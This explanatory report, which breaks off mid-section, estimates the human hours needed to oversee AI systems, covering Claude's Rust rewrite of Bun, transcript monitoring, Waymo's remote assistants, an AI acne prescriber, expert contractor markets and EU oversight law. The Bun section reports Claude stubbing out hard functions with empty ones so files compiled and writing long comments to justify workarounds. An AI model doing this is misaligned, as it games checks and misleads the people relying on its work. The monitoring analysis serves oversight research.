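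In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents also makes people worse at it. They draw on the irony of automation, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people out of the supervisor's role, training them to notice fatigue, and designing software that makes them stop and think at important points. Each of these measures increases the amount of human attention that oversight needs.

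Most of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from AI writing tools, and experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which is at least weak evidence against a steady decline. But expertise matters when something goes wrong. Among Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, 15 percent of those with an expert user ended in a success that Anthropic could verify, compared with 4 percent of those with a novice. Junior positions fell from 27 to 9 percent of Anthropic's technical hires, and Hochstein worries that if the whole industry cuts junior hiring, there will eventually be no senior engineers.

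### One engineer and a million lines

Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, shows how one person can supervise far more code than they could read. Bun's programmers had written most of it in Zig, a language that requires them to manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused crashes and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. The work took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at its peak. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

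The translation covered about 49,000 lines of the original program per day. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines, or about 92,000 per day. If a line of code contains five words and a person reads code as quickly as prose, at 250 words per minute, reading one day's new lines would take almost 31 hours. Both assumptions are probably generous. Reading all the new lines would take 336 hours, more than the 264 hours in 11 days. Reading the original code for comparison would add nearly 180 hours. At its fastest, Claude wrote 1,300 lines per minute, 26 times this reader's speed.

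Sumner instead put time into the process that produced the code. He first talked with Claude for three hours about how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before running it on the rest.

For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the first copy's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume the code was wrong and find out why. A fourth copy made the corrections. The Rust compiler then found about 16,000 errors, which Claude worked through in the same way. The next step was to run Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both the old and new versions. Before accepting the rewrite, Sumner confirmed that the tests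 were really running, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

When Claude repeated a mistake, Sumner changed its instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. At one point, Claude was replacing difficult functions with empty ones to get files to compile, and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies of Claude to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and within a few hours both problems had stopped. Sumner had to make the correction only once because it applied to every file that followed.

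Sumner also read a lot of the code side by side with the original, and spent most of the 11 days monitoring the work. Assuming ten hours a day, that is about 110 hours of oversight, or less than seven minutes per thousand new lines. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the translation by hand.

The rewrite introduced 19 known defects, all since fixed. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. Zig always ran the code inside a certain kind of check, while the Rust compiler removed the check and the code inside it from the version released to users. The debugging version still worked, but a feature that updates a web page as its code changes stopped working for some users. The compiler had accepted the line, the tests had passed, and the reviewers had missed the problem or failed to get it fixed. The rewrite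 also fixed 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig release.

Few projects are this easy to check. Sumner had a working program to compare with and a large set of tests that didn't depend on the new code. With a new program, people first have to decide what it should do. If an agent writes both the program and its tests, a misunderstanding can end up in both, and the tests will still pass.

### Choosing which transcripts people read

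Automatic filtering can greatly reduce how much people need to read when software can recognize a failure. Since the rewrite, Bun's team has run its file-parsing code about 100 billion times on automatically generated inputs. When an input reveals a bug, Claude proposes a fix and a person reviews it. These runs have led to around 15 proposed fixes.

AI companies can filter transcripts, the records of what agents did, in a similar way. An automatic monitor, often a language model, scores every transcript on how suspicious it looks. People then read the highest-scoring ones, ideally along with a random sample of the rest. METR screens its test runs for cheating this way. But a harmful action can look very much like ordinary work, so a transcript monitor will make many more mistakes than software that looks for crashes.

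Two Anthropic studies show roughly how much a model can read. For the February study, Claude classified 998,481 tool calls, and the later study covered about 400,000 sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting users' data themselves, so they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. At 38 minutes per session, 128 people working full time would have needed a year, or about 256,000 hours in total, to read all 400,000 sessions.

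Suppose a company had to monitor those 400,000 sessions for serious harm, and 40 of them contained some. If the monitor flagged 400 sessions, including 32 of the 40 harmful ones, a small team could manage to read them all. This would take about 256 hours, or 8 hours for each harmful session found.

The other eight harmful sessions would be much harder to find. They would be scattered among 399,600 unflagged ones, so a person reading at random would need about 32,000 hours to find each one. A random sample of realistic size also can't show that the monitor is working well. If people spent 320 hours reading 500 unflagged sessions and found no harm, up to about 0.6 percent of the rest, or 2,400 sessions, could still be harmful.

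A quicker test is to slip transcripts with known problems into the monitor's workload and count how many it flags, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands among approval prompts. This takes little reading and measures the monitor's catch rate directly, but only for the kinds of harm someone thought to include.

Checking a monitor's labels by hand can also show which way it tends to err. If a safety monitor overestimated human involvement, as Claude did in Anthropic's February study, it would label some unsupervised actions as supervised, and people might never review them.

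A monitor also needs to see enough of the run. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, but it has no reliable way to connect the separate requests that customers' own agents send to its models. Renaming a chat account is routine for an administrator, and it looks wrong only to someone who can also see that the agent's task was to ask Alex Turner a question.

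## Staffing oversight of robotaxis and an AI prescriber

Developers who use coding agents mostly supervise them alongside their other work, so their oversight hours are hard to count separately. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, employs people whose job is to help its cars, and has published how many are on duty. In Utah, the startup Nolla Health lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments under a plan that reduces physician review as the number of patients grows.

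### Answering the car's questions

A Waymo car drives itself and requests help from a person when its software calls for it. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), it does this in ambiguous situations, sometimes even when it could confidently continue. A remote assistant might check whether the car is empty or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car then accepts or rejects the advice. The exchange usually lasts seconds, and the assistant then returns to a shared pool to await a request from any other car. Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an answer arrives.

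Assistants can't steer the cars. The closest thing to remote driving is a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, which Waymo had used only in training as of February 2026. Assistants also don't watch cars that haven't sent a help request, so they avoid the long, uneventful monitoring that leads to the vigilance decrement.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. Many of those cars are parked or charging. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so at an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, about 1,200 cars are moving at a typical moment, or 17 per assistant. Keeping 70 assistants on duty day and night takes almost 300 full-time employees, before allowing for vacations and illness.

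Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo gives about 400,000 rides a week, so the average ride could receive at most 1 minute and 46 seconds of an assistant's attention. The actual figure is lower, because assistants spend some time waiting for requests and the most senior ones also deal with crashes, police and towing.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars need help from remote assistants. Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles, and all refused to answer (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). Waymo called the number a trade secret but said that requests per mile had fallen as its software improved. If each request took an assistant 30 seconds, 70 assistants could answer at most 3.5 requests per ride, a limit too high to show much about how independent the cars are.

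Assistants don't always answer requests correctly. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The companies had all assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. One incident can't show how often assistants make mistakes, but it shows that the car won't always catch them.

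### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights at major intersections. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Waymo's cars froze mid-ride across the city. Videos on social media showed several stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

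In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explained what had happened. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

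The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it was starting out, and they had worked in smaller outages. It said it was now adjusting them to suit its current scale. The main change was a fleet-wide software update that alerts cars to regional outages so they can cross dark intersections "more decisively." Waymo also promised to improve its emergency plans and update its training for first responders.

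Waymo didn't announce any increase in the number of assistants. In terms of the oversight formula, it reduced the review share instead of adding human hours. That is reasonable if the cars rarely needed the help, and the 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they could drive safely without it. But the update also removes some human checks in the same unusual conditions for which Waymo had once wanted them.

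### When requests arrive together

Staff who seem underworked can suddenly be overwhelmed. Suppose ten assistants serve 400 cars in one city, and each answer takes 30 seconds, so they can give 20 answers a minute. On an ordinary day each car asks for help once every 40 minutes, which makes ten requests a minute and keeps the assistants busy half the time. If the cars ask independently of one another, about 96 percent of requests reach a free assistant immediately, and the rest wait an average of six seconds.

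Then the power fails, and 300 of the cars request help with a dark traffic light within the same minute. The assistants can give 20 answers a minute, so even if they ignore every other request, the last car waits 15 minutes and the average car almost eight. Each car needs help again at the next dark light, so it can cross only one dark intersection every 15 minutes, which is slower than walking.

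Answering all 300 requests within a minute would take 150 assistants, who would be busy about 3 percent of the time on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of requests would require far fewer assistants. If only one dark traffic light in 20 prompted a request, the original ten assistants could answer the resulting 15 requests within a minute.

Average demand is a good guide to staffing only when requests are independent, because busy moments for some cars then coincide with quiet ones for others. In this example, more than 20 independent requests would arrive in only about one minute out of 600, and 300 would essentially never arrive at once. In a power cut, the requests are correlated because a single cause produces many of them.

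Waymo shares its assistants between cities, so someone who was just helping a car in Phoenix can answer one in San Francisco if they have the right certification. This helps in a local emergency, but much less when a problem affects the whole fleet, as a faulty software update could.

AI agents in an office could cause the same problem. If hundreds of them depend on a database that fails overnight, they may all stop and ask the same engineer what to do. Their questions would be nearly identical, though, so software could group them and apply one answer to every agent. Notifying a whole fleet of cars about an outage works in much the same way, because the cars no longer have to detect it and ask about it separately.

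Two other companies described what they do when their staff can't keep up. Zoox, which also runs robotaxis, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will bring in more, transfer requests to another center, or make fewer robotaxis available. Aurora said that if nobody answers one of its driverless trucks, the truck makes a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Reducing availability works best when demand builds gradually, because it doesn't help cars that are already stuck. Pulling over requires space, which a crowded city street may not have.

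### Prescriptions with less and less review

The Utah pilot sets its human workload mostly in advance. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla's system would write acne prescriptions under three stages of physician review. The patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and 10 to 15 minutes later the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. It prescribes only treatments applied to the skin. Nolla's clinicians handle anything else, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

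ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription, and both must approve it before it reaches the patient. From then until the 500th patient, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. After that, a physician checks a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalated to a clinician.

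Nolla hasn't published how long a review takes. Assuming five minutes, the schedule requires the following time:

| Stage | Reviews per patient | Physician time per patient | Physician time per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 2 | 10 minutes | 167 hours |
| Up to the 500th patient | 1 | 5 minutes | 83 hours |
| Later patients, sample only | 0.1 | 30 seconds | 8 hours |

The first 500 patients would take about 50 hours of review. KSL says the middle stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would extend that stage to about the 600th patient and add eight hours. Either way, the review time per patient eventually falls by a factor of 20.

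That reduction probably matters a lot to the business, because subscriptions start at $4.99 a month. If a physician costs $150 an hour (another assumption), the two reviews in the opening stage cost $25, or five months of fees, while the monthly sample costs $1.25 per patient.

The last row of the table leaves out side effects and escalations. Acne treatments applied to the skin often cause irritation. If 20 percent of patients reported a side effect, physicians would have to review 280 of every 1,000 cases instead of 100, which would take about 23 hours. Patients can also message a physician at any time, and the review schedule doesn't include the time physicians spend answering.

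Nolla can't reduce review just by signing up more patients. The first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks, respectively. To advance, the company also needs written state approval, at least 95 percent agreement between the AI and physicians, and no serious adverse events. An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI system handles prescription renewals, suggests that advancing could take longer than the minimum. After about three months, a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request, although nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

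Even good early results would leave considerable uncertainty. As with a clean sample of 500 transcripts, finding no serious adverse events in 500 patients wouldn't rule out a true rate of about 0.6 percent. If physicians agreed with the AI on 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 89 and 98 percent. Nolla tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before launch, which should reduce the uncertainty if those cases resembled its real patients.

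### What a sample misses

If an error affects a fraction p of prescriptions and a physician reviews n of them at random, the chance that the sample contains no example of the error is

P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, so its 10 percent sample contains 100. A physician who spread the work out would review about 25 a week. The chance of missing an error entirely is then:

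| How often the error occurs | Week (25 reviews) | Month (100 reviews) | Year (1,200 reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 60% | 13% | Under 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 78% | 37% | Under 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 90% | 30% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Over 99% | 99% | 89% |

A weekly sample is more likely than not to miss any type of error that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 37 cases. For a monthly sample, the threshold is about 1 in 145. Weekly review can find errors several weeks earlier than monthly review, but it doesn't find more of them over the month.

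An error that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions would affect about 12 patients a year, and there is a 30 percent chance that none of them would appear in the sample. The table also assumes that the physician recognizes every error. If the physician caught only half of the errors in the sample, the chance of missing this error for a whole year would rise to 55 percent.

The extra reviews partly make up for this weakness. A patient with a bad rash will probably report it, and a physician will then review the case whether or not it is in the sample. Patients who don't improve can also reach a clinician through the weekly check-ins that KSL describes. The sample matters most for mistakes that patients don't notice, such as treating a condition that only looks like acne.

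### Help on request and planned sampling

Waymo needs people who can respond within seconds whenever a car requests help, while Nolla's physicians can do most of their reviewing when it suits them. If the number of patients doubled in a week, the sample of cases to review would double too, but a physician could check the extra cases a few days later without leaving anyone waiting. The tradeoff is that after the first 100 patients, a physician will usually see a mistake only after the patient has received the prescription.

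Help on request also concentrates people's time on cases that are difficult for the machine, whereas most of a random sample is likely to be routine. But a car won't request help when it makes a mistake with high confidence, and a random sample can include such mistakes. Both companies combine the two methods to some extent. Waymo's supervisors check samples of the assistants' work, and Nolla's system can pass a case to a clinician.

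A single fault that affects many cases can leave every robotaxi waiting for help from the same few people, but it makes an AI prescriber's errors easier to find by sampling. Suppose a software update made Nolla's system choose the wrong treatment for 5 percent of patients. A weekly sample of 25 would have a 72 percent chance of including at least one of these cases, but by then about 12 patients would have received the wrong prescription. A monthly sample would almost certainly include one, but by then the number would be about 50.

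## The supply of people paid to judge AI work

Waymo's assistants and Nolla's physicians each work on a single product, but a company that trains a general-purpose AI system needs people who can judge contracts, medical advice, physics and hundreds of other kinds of work. Many AI companies buy this judgment by the hour from firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit contractors. Mercor's revenue and pay rates are public enough to allow a rough estimate of the hours it sells.

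### From general labelers to professionals

The people who compared clips of simulated robots needed only short instructions. To train chatbots, companies like Scale AI and Surge AI hired thousands of workers to write sample answers and rate the chatbots' answers, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Chatbots trained this way sounded intelligent but were often too unreliable to be of much use.

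Automatic tests can check code, but they can't distinguish a good financial analysis from a bad one. AI companies have therefore paid billions of dollars to professionals who write detailed standards for good work in their fields. According to Contrary Research, annotators at Surge AI compared answers and explained their choices, while specialists wrote rubrics.

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting site that used AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies. It changed its business after many AI developers asked it to find professionals who could produce training data. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* gives Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 as $614 million, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent of that revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models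 behind products like ChatGPT. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Surge AI may be larger. It had revenue of $1.4 billion in 2025 (Moreau, 2026, *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*). The research firm Sacra says it has about 50,000 expert contractors and 130 full-time employees. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Scale AI had sales of $870 million in 2024, before a $14.3 billion deal with Meta, which reportedly benefited Surge.

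Older labeling businesses are changing too. Experts now make up 30 percent of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States.

### What an hour costs

Recruiters offer civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, specialists in condensed matter physics $170 and software engineers up to $120. Radiologists can earn up to $375 an hour through Mercor, according to a *Financial Times* profile summarized by Ben's Bites. People without a specialty earn less, though often more than in an ordinary office job. In a listing titled *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, Mercor offers $50 to $60 an hour for 10 to 20 hours a week. Applicants must have a few years of work experience or be current or recent postgraduate students.

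These are rates at the better-paying firms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the public job boards of many such platforms and found 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. It calculates the median advertised rate at each platform, which differs greatly within the same field:

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
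| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of the gap arises because platforms hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the median for law, medicine and finance combined is $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The jobs probably differ too. A "medicine" role could involve diagnosing a difficult case or checking that a transcript spells drug names correctly.

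Advertised rates also leave out unpaid time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, describes complaints from data workers in the United States about low wages, unpaid training and waiting for work. Someone who is paid $50 an hour but spends one unpaid hour for every four paid ones earns $40 an hour overall.

### Five million registered, 30,000 at work

In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote in November of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train AI models. They can't all be working at once, because the company pays its contractors about $4 million a day in total, which would be 80 cents each if five million people shared it.

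The number who work in a given week is far smaller. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August that the $4 million went to 30,000 contractors, which is 0.6 percent of five million.

Most of the others are probably people who signed up and are waiting for an offer, or who once did a project. According to earlier figures from Sacra, Mercor had a pool of more than 300,000 professionals. It had hired over 100,000 of them (about a third) at some point, and more than 30,000 (about a tenth) were active each week.

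Mercor's reported number of contractors has hardly changed while its payments have grown. Felicis, one of its investors, reported in 2025 that the company paid 30,000 experts $1.5 million a day at an average of $85 an hour, or about 4 hours of work per person per week. Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026), in *When you go from $2 million a month to $2 million*, reported more than 30,000 active contractors and over $2 million a day in May 2026. At $4 million a day and the average of more than $95 an hour that Mercor now advertises, the same 30,000 people would each be working almost 10 hours a week. Either contractors are working much longer hours, or "30,000" is an old round number and the real count has risen.

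### How many hours the money buys

The number of paid hours can be estimated from Mercor's revenue:

hours = G × s / w

Sacra puts contractors' share of gross revenue at 60 to 70 percent, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) puts it at about two-thirds. Contractors therefore received between $368 million and $430 million in the first half of 2026. At the 2025 average of $85 an hour, this paid for 4.3 to 5.1 million hours, which is the work of about 4,300 to 5,100 people if a full-time job is 1,000 hours in six months.

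The result depends heavily on the hourly rate:

| Average pay per hour | Hours in six months | Full-time equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 7.4–8.6 million | 7,400–8,600 people |
| $85 | 4.3–5.1 million | 4,300–5,100 people |
| $95 | 3.9–4.5 million | 3,900–4,500 people |
| $150 | 2.5–2.9 million | 2,500–2,900 people |

Mercor's advertised average hourly rate may not be the right one for estimating how many hours it buys. Suppose a lawyer works 5 hours a week at $150 an hour and a generalist works 20 hours at $50. The average of their rates is $100, but together they earn $1,750 for 25 hours, or $70 an hour. If Mercor's lower-paid contractors also work longer, the company buys more hours than its advertised average implies. Bonuses have the opposite effect because they increase payouts without adding hours.

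The estimate also covers a period of rapid growth. By August, Mercor was paying $4 million a day. At $95 an hour, that is about 42,000 hours of work a day, or the equivalent of about 7,400 people working 40-hour weeks.

Surge AI doesn't appear to publish comparable pay figures, so its estimate is much rougher. If it also paid out 60 to 70 percent of its $1.4 billion 2025 revenue at $95 an hour, it would have paid for the work of 4,400 to 5,200 full-time people. Adding Mercor's August figure gives a total of about 12,000. Surge may keep a larger share of its revenue than Mercor, which would lower the total, but counting the dozens of smaller platforms would raise it.

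Twelve thousand full-time people is a small workforce for reviewing what AI agents do. Reading the 400,000 Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's study would take about 256,000 hours. At its August pace, Mercor's entire workforce would take six days and cost about $24 million in contractor pay. Few of those contractors are software engineers, so the job would actually take much longer.

### How much of the work is judging

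Many of these hours go into making training material. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes a former content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a Mercor project with hundreds of others. They wrote questions a person might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed checklist of what made the answer ideal. According to the Chinese account in 凤凰网, each task took several hours and then went to other workers for review.

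Only that last step involved checking finished work, and people had produced that work. Katya's second project was closer to oversight. She rated a chatbot's conversations with users on how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate.

Mercor's revenue figures don't separate the two kinds of work. If a quarter of the hours in the first half of 2026 went to judging AI outputs, that would be 1.1 to 1.3 million hours, or the work of little more than 1,000 full-time people. The true share could be much higher or lower.

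The hours spent writing checklists still belong in an oversight budget, because an automatic judge can reuse the checklists, as one did with PaperBench's rubrics. Hours spent writing ideal answers are harder to count as oversight, because those answers are used to train a model rather than to check its work.

An AI company also cannot treat these workers as a standing team of overseers. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started and was canceled a few days later. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, and the introductory meeting was 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Short projects suit a developer who needs a batch of training data, but monitoring for dangerous behavior requires people who stay from month to month and remember what they have seen.

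### Whether higher pay brings more experts

The strongest evidence against a shortage is how quickly the workforce has grown with only a fairly small increase in average pay. Since 2025, the hours Mercor pays for have risen from about 18,000 a day to 42,000, while its average pay has risen by about 12 percent, from $85 to $95 an hour. Pay for the rarest specialists could have risen more.

Some of the new workers had few other choices. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) found professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, and recent graduates with advanced degrees in a very weak job market, along with employees who do the work after hours. Katya had lost her marketing career to automation. AI companies may have to pay more to keep these people if other employers start hiring them again, though the supply could grow further if AI displaces more professionals.

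Even if there are plenty of lawyers, few may be able to judge a particular piece of legal work. Suppose 200 people in the world can reliably assess a new result in some narrow field, and each is willing to sell three hours a week. That gives 600 hours, or the work of 15 full-time people. Experts needed 109 minutes to grade a GDPval task for the first time, and at that rate these 200 people could complete about 330 reviews a week. Doubling the pay might persuade each of them to work six hours, but it can't quickly increase the number of experts.

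Those experts also have other important work. A radiologist who spends an hour grading a model's diagnosis has one less hour to read patients' scans. At $375 an hour, an AI company can outbid many hospitals for a few evenings of a radiologist's time each month, but if it hired thousands of radiologists full-time, there would be noticeably fewer left to read patients' scans.

Even experts who are willing to judge AI work may no longer know enough to do it well. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts with PhDs answer about 65 percent correctly, and by 2026 the leading model answered about 94 percent. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so an expert with enough time and good references could still catch mistakes in work they couldn't have done themselves. But a grader who relies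 on their own first answer will often mark the model wrong when it is right.

### When practice disappears

The same article argues that the people who remain qualified may lose their skill as AI systems take over the work that kept them in practice. Mitchell and colleagues made a similar argument about people who supervise agents. The author asks when a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, without writing any, would lose the ability to notice what a contract has left out.

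This is plausible, but the article doesn't measure reviewers' skills over time. Its best evidence concerns automation bias, which is closely related to the complacency of people who answer approval prompts. In flight-simulator studies, professional pilots made errors around 55 percent of the time when they had the information needed to catch the system's mistake, so a shortage of skill isn't needed to explain the result.

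Judging AI work part-time offers some protection against losing skill. A radiologist who grades AI diagnoses for four hours a week and reads scans for the other 36 gets plenty of practice. Writing ideal answers without AI is also practice. The protection weakens if hospitals or law firms give the ordinary work to AI too, because the radiologist, for example, would then not read scans unaided in either job.

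The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. If every reviewer spent 10 percent of their time on this practice, an organization would need about 11 percent more reviewers to check the same amount of work. New experts also need somewhere to learn. A radiologist trains for years before anyone would pay $375 for their opinion, so the cuts in junior hiring that worry Hochstein would eventually reduce the supply of graders too.

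### Overseers that no market counts

Most people who check AI systems probably don't think of it as their job. A programmer who reads an agent's code, or a nurse who questions an automatic alert, appears in employment figures as a programmer or a nurse. Their employers already pay for their time, so it looks free to the company that made the AI system.

If one million developers each answered 100 approval prompts a day at 5 seconds each, they would spend about 139,000 hours a day, more than three times the hours Mercor was buying in August. The number of developers is an assumption, and automatic approval has since replaced many of those prompts. If a company's 5,000 employees spent 22 percent of their time managing agents, as Anthropic's do, that would equal the work of 1,100 full-time people.

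These overseers have a big advantage over hired graders because they know what they wanted. A contractor can see that a program deletes a folder, but only the folder's owner knows whether that matters. But nobody chose these overseers for their skill at catching mistakes, and they have their own work to finish.

An AI company can therefore lower its oversight budget by moving the work to its customers. A feature that asks users to confirm each step adds almost nothing to the company's budget but may take each user an hour a day. A fair count of the human time an oversight method needs would include both the company's time and the users' time.

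### The duty of oversight in European law

European law will soon require many employers to provide their own overseers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

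Neither duty applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that entered into force on July 27. According to the National Law Review, the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade association, gives August 2, 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery.

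How many people this will take depends on what counts as effective oversight. For most systems, the Act doesn't set a minimum share of decisions that a person must review. Suppose an employer uses AI to screen 200,000 job applications a year. If a person spends three minutes on each, the work takes 10,000 hours, or five full-time employees. If a person reviews only one in ten, the work takes half of one employee's time. A person is still in charge, but nobody looks at the other 180,000 applications.

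The Act is stricter about systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which doubles the human time per match.

The World Economic Forum article points out that a law that guarantees a person the chance to intervene can't guarantee that they will know when to do so. It calls for rules that require a demonstrated ability to override the system. An employer could test this with planted errors, as Anthropic did with approval prompts. At three minutes each, 100 test applications a year would take five hours, and they would show whether reviewers were catching anything in the other 10,000 hours.

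## How human hours grow with task length and capability

The oversight budgets in the preceding cases range from a few minutes a day to hundreds of thousands of hours. This table sets them side by side:

| Case | One judgment | Number | Time each | Total hours | Review share | Catch rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari game learned from preferences | Compare two clips | 5,500 | 3–5 seconds | About 5 | 0.55% | Unknown | Measured |
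| Llama 2 | Compare two answers | 1,418,091 | 2 minutes | 47,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Number reported, time assumed |
| Blocking in Pong | Check one frame | About 20,000 | 0.8 seconds | 4.4 | 100% at first | No catastrophes | Measured |
| Training by debate | Judge one debate | 1 million | 4 minutes | 67,000 | 100% | 88% of verdicts right | Number and time assumed, accuracy measured |
| GDPval, one model | Compare two pieces of work | 1,980 | About 1 hour | About 2,000 | 100% | Unknown | Time measured, total calculated |
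| Approval prompts, one developer | Allow one command | 100 a day | 5 seconds | 0.14 a day | 100% | 13.6% | Number and time assumed, catch rate measured |
| Claude Code sessions | Read one session | 400,000 | 38 minutes | 256,000 | 100% | Unknown | Number reported, time estimated |
| Waymo | Answer one request | Undisclosed | Seconds | 11,760 a week on duty | Undisclosed | Unknown | Staffing reported |
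| Nolla, after the early stages | Review one prescription | 100 per 1,000 patients | 5 minutes | 8 | 10% | Unknown | Share planned, time assumed |

The three largest totals depend on times that nobody measured. If a Llama 2 comparison took four minutes instead of two, that project would have needed about 95,000 hours.

The hours are also a poor measure of how much protection people provide. The Pong overseer and the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment both had a review share of 100 percent, but very different catch rates.

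### What each method saves and what it costs

Anthropic's Plan Mode reduces N, the number of decisions, in the formula H = N × q × t. Anthropic describes it as a Claude Code feature that shows the user a whole plan to edit and approve before the agent does anything. A developer who would have spent 8 minutes on 100 prompts can spend the same 8 minutes on one plan. But the agent may not follow a good plan, and the plan may not show what a particular command will do.

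Reward models, trained blockers and random samples reduce q, the review share, but the developer then has to accept an automatic judge's mistakes or the rare errors that a sample misses.

Debate reduces t, the time each judgment takes, because a judge can read 900 words instead of a 5,000-word story. The judge then depends on each debater to point out the other's mistakes. Rubrics also reduce t, but experts first have to spend days writing them.

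Some of the time saved on one kind of oversight goes into another. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. Suppose five developers each save 8 minutes a day on prompts, or 200 minutes a week together. If their output rises from 40 pull requests a week to 50 and each takes 20 minutes to review, reviewing the extra 10 takes all 200 minutes.

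### When tasks get eight times longer

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 runs a day, each on a task that would take a skilled person 2 hours. If review takes 10 percent of the task length, each run needs 12 minutes of review. The company needs 200 hours of review a day, or 25 reviewers working 8 hours each.

If the tasks grow to 16 hours, each review takes 96 minutes and the company needs 200 reviewers. With the original 25, it can check only 125 runs a day, or one in eight. The protection that remains also depends on the catch rate. Here is the share of harmful runs that reviewers would stop if they caught 80 percent of those they saw (an assumed figure), or only 13.6 percent, like Anthropic's testers:

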